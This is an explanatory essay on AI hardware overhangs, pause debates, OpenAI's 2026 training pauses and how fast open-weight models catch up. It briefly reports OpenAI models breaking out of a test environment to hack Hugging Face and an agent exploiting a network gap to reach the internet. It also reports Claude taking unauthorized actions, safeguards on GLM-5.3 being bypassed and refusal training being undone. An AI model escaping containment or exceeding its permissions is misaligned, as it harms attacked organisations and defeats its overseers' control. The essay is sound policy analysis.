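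The size of the effect today is uncertain. Each improvement helps with some tasks and not others, so the gains don't simply multiply. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, which may leave less for anyone else to find. Nobody can measure an overhang directly, because the only way to learn that a model has a hidden ability is to draw it out.

Drawing out a model's unused ability also reduces the overhang, but it makes harm possible, whereas removing carbon dioxide from the air reduces harm. Deleting the model would get rid of the ability safely, but only if nobody else has a copy.

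### Another year of chips and another year of carbon

Chips and methods multiply each other. If computing power grows by a factor a in a year, and better methods make each unit of it go b times as far, then:

growth in usable computation = a × b

If a is 2.6 and b is 2.8, usable computation grows about 7.3-fold a year. Across the range for b, growth runs from about 4.7-fold to 13.8-fold. The table compares this with carbon dioxide emissions, which were 42 billion tonnes in 2025 and have totalled about 2,640 billion tonnes since 1850.

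| | Growth in a year | Share of the total added in the past year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide ever emitted | 1.016 times | 1.6% | 63 years |
| Computing power of AI chips | 2.6 times | 62% | 9 months |
| Usable computation | 7.3 times | 86% | 4 months |

The carbon row assumes that emissions stay flat. The 86% in the last row includes old chips that now do more because of better methods.

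Waiting one more year to stop increases the carbon total by 1.6% but multiplies the total computing power of AI chips by 2.6. Older additions matter far less for AI than for carbon. More than half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 was emitted before 1990, which is why past emissions play such a large part in arguments about fair shares. If every AI chip sold before 2024 had vanished at the end of 2025, growth at 2025's pace would have replaced the lost computing power in about a month.

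None of this shows how much harm another year does. The TCRE converts tonnes into degrees, but nobody has found a similar number for AI. Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into an index, and the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year on it since late 2024, while the inputs to training multiplied. Each year adds the same amount to the index, as each year of flat emissions does to warming. But the points don't measure harm. Another 14 could make a model slightly better at writing emails, or let it do something dangerous that no earlier model could do.

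The comparison also depends on computing power growing at its current rate, which can't last unless AI transforms the economy. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If computing power grew by only 20% a year, the past year's additions would make up 17% of the total instead of 62%. Old chips, and how quickly they wear out, would then matter more.

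### Dependence and weakened institutions

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a very different stock, which is accumulated damage to society. Most writing on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, is about a sudden disaster caused by an extremely capable system. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and proposes an "accumulative" one alongside it, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs wear down trust, markets and democratic institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

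This could happen only if societies recover more slowly than AI damages them. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage a year and collapse becomes possible at 100. If damage lasts five years on average, the total levels off at 50 and never reaches 100. If it lasts 20 years on average, the total heads towards 200 and passes 100 after about 14 years. Kasirzadeh adds that the harms can make one another worse, so damage would grow faster as it accumulated. She doesn't estimate the threshold, and nobody has good figures for the recovery time either.

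The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes as a defender of the usual view, uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event," not a series of events that add up to something terrible. The disagreement is partly about words, since Kasirzadeh's story also ends with a triggering event, which Ord could call the catastrophe. But the two views suggest different precautions. Someone who fears the trigger will concentrate on the most capable AI systems, while someone who fears the build-up will also want to repair courts, newspapers and power grids. The accumulative view is harder to test, because under it a society can look healthy until shortly before it fails.

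Dependence on AI, meaning the loss of the skills people need to manage without it, is easier to observe. The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging help from AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. This share measures use rather than dependence, because people who still have those skills can stop using AI without trouble.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such a loss among doctors in Poland. They studied colonoscopies at four centres that had started using AI to help spot growths that can turn into cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. If the loss is real, it would remain even if the software were removed, but practice could presumably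 reverse it. That gets harder once the doctors who learned to work without AI have retired.

### Stocks that protect

Delay means postponing cuts when people talk about carbon dioxide, but in AI they use the word for postponing either limits on AI or the next generation of models. Either delay can raise or lower the risk from AI, because knowledge and defences that reduce it also build up over time.

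A rough model treats the risk as depending on the ratio of dangerous ability to protection. If dangerous ability doubles in a year and protection grows by half, the ratio rises by a third. If protection triples instead, the ratio falls by a third, even with no limits on ability. If developers hold dangerous ability level for a year while protection grows by 20%, the ratio falls by 17%. If protection doesn't grow during that year, the pause only delays the risk. The ratio may understate the risk, since attackers need only one gap and a hundred good defences may not make up for it.

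Software repairs accumulate because a fixed flaw stays fixed, although programmers keep adding new flaws. But a fix protects only the people who have installed it, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. So far defenders seem to be coping. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, but three months is short and a poll could miss a small increase.

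Skill at measuring AI also accumulates, but it goes out of date. Once every new model gets full marks on a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, so they have to keep writing harder ones. Better measures can still be useful. Li's measure of how much work AI agents can do on the world's chips rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, so a regulator who watched only computing power would have badly underestimated the growth in what agents can do.

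Safety research lasts as long as other knowledge does, and some of it adds to both sides of the ratio. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgments of their answers. This technique made models easier to direct, but it also helped make ChatGPT popular enough to set off the boom in chip buying. A year of safety research is therefore most useful when the work doesn't also make models more powerful, or when developers are not racing to use the results.

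Legal capacity can disappear faster than any of these. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. Enforcement was weak even when the rules were strict. By the end of 2025, smugglers had taken an estimated 660,000 H100 equivalents into China, about a third of the country's computing power. Those chips will keep working for years, even though a government can change its rules in a day.

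## Would a pause in AI development store up danger?

A pause in training could store up some danger, because chips and better methods would keep accumulating while nobody used them to build more capable models. Several years' worth of progress might arrive at once when the pause ended. This is the hardware overhang argument. There is little historical evidence of such jumps, and the size of any jump after an AI pause would depend mostly on whether the pause also covered chips and on how it ended.

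### The argument and where it came from

The argument has five steps:

1. A law or an agreement stops companies from training more capable models.
2. Chips keep accumulating and methods keep improving.
3. The restriction suddenly ends.
4. Companies quickly turn the extra chips and better methods into much more capable models.
5. The jump is more dangerous than steady progress to the same level, because people have less time to study each new model and adapt to it.

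Unused computing power builds up during a pause in AI development, so accumulation is a reason not to pause, whereas with carbon dioxide it is a reason to stop early. Barnett (2023) warns in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that AI ability could jump "almost overnight" once companies can use all their computing power again, and that a longer pause would probably make the jump larger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was considering what happens if the first software as capable as a human mind arrives late. The world may already have enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed, and AI could go from human level to far beyond it very quickly. This could happen without a pause, because it only requires software to lag behind hardware.

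In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the idea to argue for building advanced AI sooner. He wrote that there would then be less spare computing power for it to use, so progress after that point would be slower and people would have more time to solve the safety problems. The next month an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In the debate that followed, "overhang" came to mean the extra computing power that companies could use for training once a pause ended.

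The computing power Bostrom worried about would exist with or without a pause. A commenter on one essay about the subject estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needs only about eight to run. On those figures, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies of the model as soon as training finished.

### Two ways a pause could end

That essay, Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts), describes two simplified cases. In one, companies catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped.

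Suppose chips double every year and better methods double what each chip can do, so the usable computation in the largest training run grows fourfold a year. These growth figures are invented, and lower than the real ones. The run starts at 1 unit, and companies pause for three years:

| Usable computation in the largest run | No pause | Catches up with the old curve | Resumes at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
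| Just before the pause ends | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it ends | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Reaches 16 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| Reaches 1,024 | Year 5 | Year 5 | Year 8 |

If models become dangerous at 1,024 units, a pause followed by full catch-up doesn't delay the danger and adds a 64-fold jump. If progress instead resumes at the old rate, the pause delays the danger by three years without a jump.

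If models become dangerous at 16 units, a pause delays dangerous models by a year even if development fully catches up afterwards. But the catch-up jump goes straight past the danger level, so people lose the two years they would otherwise have had to work with the models just below it.

Most real pauses would probably end somewhere between the two cases. Call the length of the pause T, and let c be the share of the lost progress that companies recover at once. For a danger level beyond the jump:

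jump = c × T years of normal progress

time gained = (1 − c) × T years

With c at one half, a three-year pause produces an eightfold jump and gains a year and a half. A bigger jump always means less time gained. The dangerous model never arrives earlier in these cases than it would have without a pause, so the harm from an overhang is lost experience with weaker models.

Stein-Perlman is unsure how far AI progress would catch up after a pause, but gives reasons to doubt that it would catch up fully. A huge training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Better models also speed up further progress because they bring in revenue, attract researchers and investors, and help with the research. A pause would weaken all of these effects.

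He also points out that an overhang matters only if companies evade the restriction or it ends suddenly, for example because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government is alarmed by a rival's progress. So he advises governments to plan the end of a limit when they set it, perhaps by raising it gradually. In the invented example, if the limit rises eightfold each year after the pause, companies take six years to get back to the old curve, with no sudden jump. They reach 1,024 units about 16 months later than they would have without a pause.

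### What happened to other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched in 2023 for overhangs in other technologies. He looked for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had halted a technology while one of its main inputs kept improving. He checked several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on costs and production for a steady trend that stopped and then rose rapidly back to its old trend line. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

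The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and the record didn't rise much again until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the pre-war trend, before stalling again.

No other case fitted as well. The graphs for optical cables and particle accelerators have the right shape, but technical problems, rather than outside forces, caused those pauses. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger could find no data on production costs, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

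A reader suggested warships as a possible example, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships until 1936 and the US Navy grew enormously a few years later. Heninger found a jump for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The data were very unreliable, and the war explains the American shipbuilding well enough without an overhang.

Heninger concluded that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than at a faster one. Governments rarely lift restrictions completely. For instance, biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974, and in 1975 they replaced the halt with guidelines that were stricter than the earlier rules. A ban also drives away investors and students and reduces demand for the input that is supposed to keep improving during the pause.

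This is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. The only graphs that test the argument are those with a pause imposed from outside, during which an important input kept improving, and Heninger doesn't say how many there were. The land speed record is one of them, and it partly caught up after the pause.

AI may also depend on computing power more than those technologies depended on any one input. Critics replied that AI researchers have often beaten records soon after better hardware arrived, by running methods that older machines couldn't handle. In 2012 a team in Toronto made a large advance in image recognition by training a neural network, a decades-old idea, on two graphics cards made for video games. Those cards had improved without any help from AI, but AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so stopping AI development would also slow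 improvements in chips.

### Is the jump worse than the delay is good?

A blogger writing as RobertM argued in 2023 that the overhang is a side effect of a pause, and that anyone who thinks it outweighs the main effect, delay, has to show this in detail. If dangerous AI would have arrived during the pause, the pause clearly gains time.

RobertM also expects the side effect to be small, because a pause would reduce spending on chips, factories and research. In the invented example, if chips and methods each improve 1.5-fold a year during the pause instead of doubling, usable computation grows 11-fold in three years instead of 64-fold. That growth would normally take about a year and nine months, so the pause gains about a year and three months even if companies use all of the extra computation at once.

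Companies probably couldn't use the overhang from a pause all at once, because some steps in building a bigger model have to wait for others. If they took two years to use it up, and the same progress would have taken two years without a pause, safety researchers would have just as much time with the intermediate models.

One critic answered that the largest training run would be about 32,000 times bigger after a three-year pause. The critic assumed that three new generations of graphics cards would make hardware 64 times better, that methods would improve at least as much, and that companies would double their spending each year, then multiplied these gains together. But new generations come out roughly every two years, so hardware would improve eightfold in three years. The same calculation then gives a factor of about 500, which is still a very large jump.

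The critic had a stronger case in saying that people would keep buying chips to run existing models. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because use of its Astra model was straining its computing capacity. If OpenAI stopped training, customers would soon use much of the freed computing power. RobertM's argument that chip sales would fall is therefore less convincing for a pause that covers only training. OpenAI could switch the chips serving customers back to training when the pause ended.

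Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superhuman AI, argue that racing ahead wouldn't keep progress gradual anyway. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might design better methods and chips, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. They see plenty of room for improvement because a data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

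They add that in some safety work each step depends on the one before, so more researchers or earlier models can't replace the years it takes. In the invented example, this need for time favours a pause whenever catch-up is only partial. With full catch-up and a danger level of 1,024 units, though, researchers have five years with or without a pause.

Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's use of the argument an excuse because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair reason to doubt that the argument guided him in 2023, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

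In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest case that a pause would backfire. She argued that chips would keep improving during a pause. If their performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021, she calculated that it would be 16 times higher after ten years. Existing models would benefit even during the pause, because they do better when they have the computing power to try many answers and compare them. She doubted that politicians would manage to end a pause carefully and gradually. Even if they did, she argued, the hardware available for training would then improve faster than it would have without a pause.

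Belrose also expected a pause to make safety research worse. Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real models, and under a pause they would have had nothing stronger than GPT-4. She argued that they had produced little of use before 2020, when they had no general-purpose models to study. She also thought countries outside the pause would attract the least cautious researchers, and the powers needed to enforce a worldwide pause could lead to tyranny.

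Critics objected that nobody wanted the pause Belrose was arguing against, which a few countries would impose and then drop. They wanted a pause that would last until permanent rules were ready. She replied that those rules might never come. Her point about safety research is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because researchers now have models that have broken into real companies' systems and would have plenty to study during a pause. Her best argument is still that the end of a pause could be managed badly.

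### What a pause would have to stop

The most commonly proposed kind of pause would limit large training runs but let chips and methods accumulate. A broader pause could also stop chip production, or research into better algorithms. The table continues the invented example over three years. Where chips and methods keep improving, each improves 1.5-fold a year, and chips last four years on average.

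| What stops | Chips | Methods | Usable computation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Keep accumulating | Keep improving | 11 times the starting level |
| Large runs and chip production | Wear out | Keep improving | 1.6 times |
| Large runs, chip production and algorithm research | Wear out | Stay the same | 0.5 times |

Stopping chip production removes most of the overhang, and also stopping algorithm research leaves companies with less usable computation than they started with. Chip factories take years to build. One participant in the debate over RobertM's argument suggested pausing factory construction instead of training runs, because companies could not make up a five-year delay to a factory as they might make up lost time on software. But hospitals, phone makers and gamers also need chips and would object.

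Companies could still produce a jump without any new chips by putting a larger share of their existing ones into a single training run. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats this as an investment overhang, separate from the hardware and software overhangs. In its model, shrinking one of the three enlarges the others. It also finds that if very capable AI is close, pausing only software efficiency work could make the eventual jump faster, because there would be enough computing power to run more AI systems as researchers when the jump began.

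Under any of these pauses, people could keep drawing on the capability overhang in existing models and adding to defences. A ban on algorithm research is the most likely to hinder safety research, because the two overlap so much. Governments could instead let companies train new models but not release them. AI Impacts notes that companies would then go on learning how to build more powerful ones.

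### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has paused some of its own training twice this year. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Other research and product work carried on throughout, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

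On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

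Neither pause lasted long enough to test the overhang argument. In two weeks, usable computation increases by about 8% at recent growth rates for chips and methods, and the best models gain about half a point on Epoch AI's index of ability. Nobody could distinguish a jump of that size from the ordinary differences between models.

The pauses were also too narrow. OpenAI's researchers could keep improving methods, and chip makers had no reason to slow down. OpenAI's rivals didn't stop either. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did pause some work after incidents with its own models, but it had resumed most of it by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

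The aftermath of OpenAI's August pause fits Heninger's view that restrictions rarely disappear completely. OpenAI resumed with stricter rules for training, including automated monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. For that work, the extra computing more than cancels the 8% that two weeks could have stored up. OpenAI also moved its safety research to the new, more secure systems first, so some protection accumulated while other work waited.

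OpenAI's position is now almost the opposite of Altman's in 2023. The company says it will advocate international standards for deciding when AI development should slow or stop, and Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than fix the length of a delay in advance. A pause on those terms could still end suddenly when a company meets the standard, so the companies would need to agree on how fast to scale up afterwards.

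OpenAI expects to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). To test the overhang argument properly, several companies would need to stop for many months and then start again. The US government is unlikely to organize such a test soon, since President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes."

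## Does the spread of AI models make delay irreversible?

Delay becomes irreversible for a particular AI ability once somebody releases a freely downloadable model that has it. Anyone can then copy the model, and no government can recall every copy. Before the release, a rule can still limit who gets the ability. Most recent estimates put freely downloadable models four to eight months behind the best restricted ones, so governments have little time to act. Copies last indefinitely, but the harm they can do may shrink as defences improve.

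### How an ability spreads

A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own computers and lets customers use the model over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive.

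Running the model is harder than copying it, because holding its parameters in memory would take 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI within a year.

Abilities also spread between companies that keep their files secret. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls an earlier Moonshot model "somewhat distilled," and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why that model was much weaker at writing cyberattacks. This would make sense, because a rival can copy only the answers it gets.

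Methods spread too, although companies now publish less about them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but in 2023 revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Ideas still leak or move with employees who change jobs. Spies could also steal model weights.

Even without copying, falling costs would eventually spread an ability. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The cost of training language models may not fall at the same rate.

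### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Pilz and colleagues describe how spending turns into performance with one formula:

performance = A(H(spending))

H is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and A is the performance achieved with a given amount of computation. As chips and methods improve, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. This is the access effect. A fixed amount of money also buys better performance, which is the performance effect.

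Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on a training run, a smaller one can spend $100 million, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 3.6-fold a year. The smaller company reaches the leader's present level after about 1.8 years. By then the leader's $1 billion buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the leader is still ahead even though the ability has spread.

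The leading companies therefore usually discover dangerous abilities first, and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Their lead grows if they keep increasing their spending faster than everyone else, but shrinks on tasks where there is little left to improve. For example, programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra computing power has barely helped the leaders on that task since.

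In practice, followers catch up much faster than falling costs alone would allow. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 on the ability index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training computation. Better methods would normally reduce the computation needed only about 1.6-fold in that time. Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, but the error would have to be very large to explain the difference. Distillation probably helped, and training aimed at doing well on public tests may have too.

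### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. This method favoured open-weight models, because one counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. Requiring a higher score outright raised the average lag to six months.

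The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model it tested in April. CAISI chose its tests in advance, including some that aren't public, and estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved and how hard they were. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was level with models only two months old.

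The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private programming test, they scored 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate for general ability.

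The lag may be shorter for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

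Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports Epoch AI's estimate for the next version, GLM-5.3. The main estimates from this year are:

| Open-weight model | Measured by | What the test covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January–May | Epoch AI | General ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI | General ability | 8 |
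| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI | General ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI | Cyber | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, August | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Some people think the lag is almost gone. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a web design ranking when it was released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had "reset the AI race overnight." Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the gap at "a matter of weeks," according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

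Tests of hacking ability don't support that. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to attack the software inside the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 on average. The evaluators ran only a few tests, but the difference was large. Mowshowitz's guess of about six months for K3's overall lag is much more plausible than a few weeks.

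The lag also depends on whether open models are compared with an older closed model or today's best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which scored 51, matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An ability that first appeared in Fable 5 could therefore take longer than 3.4 months to reach an open-weight model. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so an ability may exist for months before public measurements of the lag begin.

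The newest open-weight models come from three countries. They include Kimi K3.1 Pro and the trillion-parameter Large 4, which Mistral of France published in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. EconoTimes reports that on one index, Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American closed model and Ergo took 177 days to match Fable 5. On a different index, Kimi was still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

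The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average rose from three months for 2023–2025 to four months in early 2026, while AISI's estimate for cyber fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Restrictions on computing power might lengthen the lag. EconoTimes reports that they could delay Z.ai's next model until 2027.

### A deadline for each ability

The lag sets a deadline for any rule meant to keep a particular ability from spreading:

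time left to act = lag − time the rule takes

The lag of open-weight models and the time needed to make a rule are both measured from the day an ability first appears in a closed model. If open-weight models trail by eight months and a rule takes six, governments have two months to use the rule before an open-weight model with that ability is released. If the rule takes ten months, it comes two months too late for that ability.

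| Time the rule takes | 4-month lag | 8-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month left | 5 months left | 7 months left |
| 6 months | 2 months late | 2 months left | 4 months left |
| 10 months | 6 months late | 2 months late | No time left |

Each year of flat carbon dioxide emissions adds the same 0.019 °C, but the harm from delaying a rule on AI depends on whether the rule is in place before release. With a known eight-month lag, a rule that takes seven months instead of six is still in time, although it leaves less time for enforcement. A rule that takes nine months is too late, and waiting another year after that adds little further harm from that ability.

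Nobody knows the release date in advance, so the chance of acting too late rises gradually. Suppose an open-weight model with the ability is equally likely to appear at any time between four and ten months from now. A rule that takes six months then has a one-in-three chance of being too late, and each further month of delay raises that chance by about 17 percentage points until month ten. Over those months, each month of delay adds about the same expected harm, as it does for carbon.

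A general rule would also cover abilities that appear later. If open models lag closed ones by eight months, a rule that takes ten months comes too late for anything closed models could do by month two, but it can still cover abilities they gain afterwards. Each month of delay adds another month's worth of abilities that the rule comes too late to cover. Some months matter much more than others. In April 2026, for example, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded.

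One of those jumps came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. A government that wanted to keep this ability out of open-weight models therefore had about five months to act.

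Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in presenting open-weight ones as dangerous. Epoch AI also estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that a model can be weaker on average and still be capable of a dangerous task.

A rule would also have to bind whoever publishes the model. An American law that restricts Amazon can't stop Z.ai from posting a model in China. Even the American government's voluntary reviews reportedly left out open-weight models as of August (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

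### What governments can take back

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The government could force the withdrawal because Anthropic had not released the models' weights. A withdrawal can't retrieve the answers customers have already received, or anything rivals have learned from them, but it stops further use.

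Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to its subscribers the day after the withdrawal (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). It released the weights on 16 June. If the US government had then decided that GLM-5.2 was too dangerous, it could have ordered American cloud companies to stop running it, but it could not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this, because anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models.

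A developer can instead weaken a dangerous ability before release and still publish a strong general model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured how well the model could write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing it. Further training might restore the ability, but this should take more work than removing a refusal.

Dependence on open-weight models is another obstacle. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese models and that removing them later would take years. Their examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

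Those companies would obey a ban, so this kind of spread is reversible, although slowly and at some expense. Criminals would keep their copies. Replacing the models also takes longer as companies build more software around them, so each year of delay in discouraging their use adds to the later work. In this respect, dependence on open-weight models resembles carbon more than the release of a single file does.

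### Does a released model stay dangerous?

A model file doesn't wear out, so in the bathtub picture it is a stock with no drain. But defenders can drain the stock of computer systems that the model could break into. If they fixed half of the remaining vulnerable systems each year, only an eighth would still be vulnerable after three years.

Several things slow that process. A published model can become more capable as people find ways to draw out abilities it already has, and attackers can learn from security fixes that users haven't yet installed. Some targets are also much harder to repair than software. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A model that could help design such agents might therefore stay dangerous for decades.

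Critics of restrictions add that the harm from a release depends on what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging open-weight models by this marginal risk, comparing them with closed models and with older tools such as search engines. By that standard, the first open-weight model that can build complete cyberattacks adds a lot of risk, while the fifth adds little. This is a fair way to judge a single release, but it can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each of ten releases made attackers 5% more effective than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make attackers 63% more effective.

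Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight off OpenAI's models when they broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

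AISI adds that people can run open-weight models without sending private data to the developer, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Another of the main reasons for wanting an open-weight model is that nobody can take it away, which is also what makes releasing one dangerous. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for 19 days in June, which couldn't have happened to a company running its own copy of GLM-5.2.

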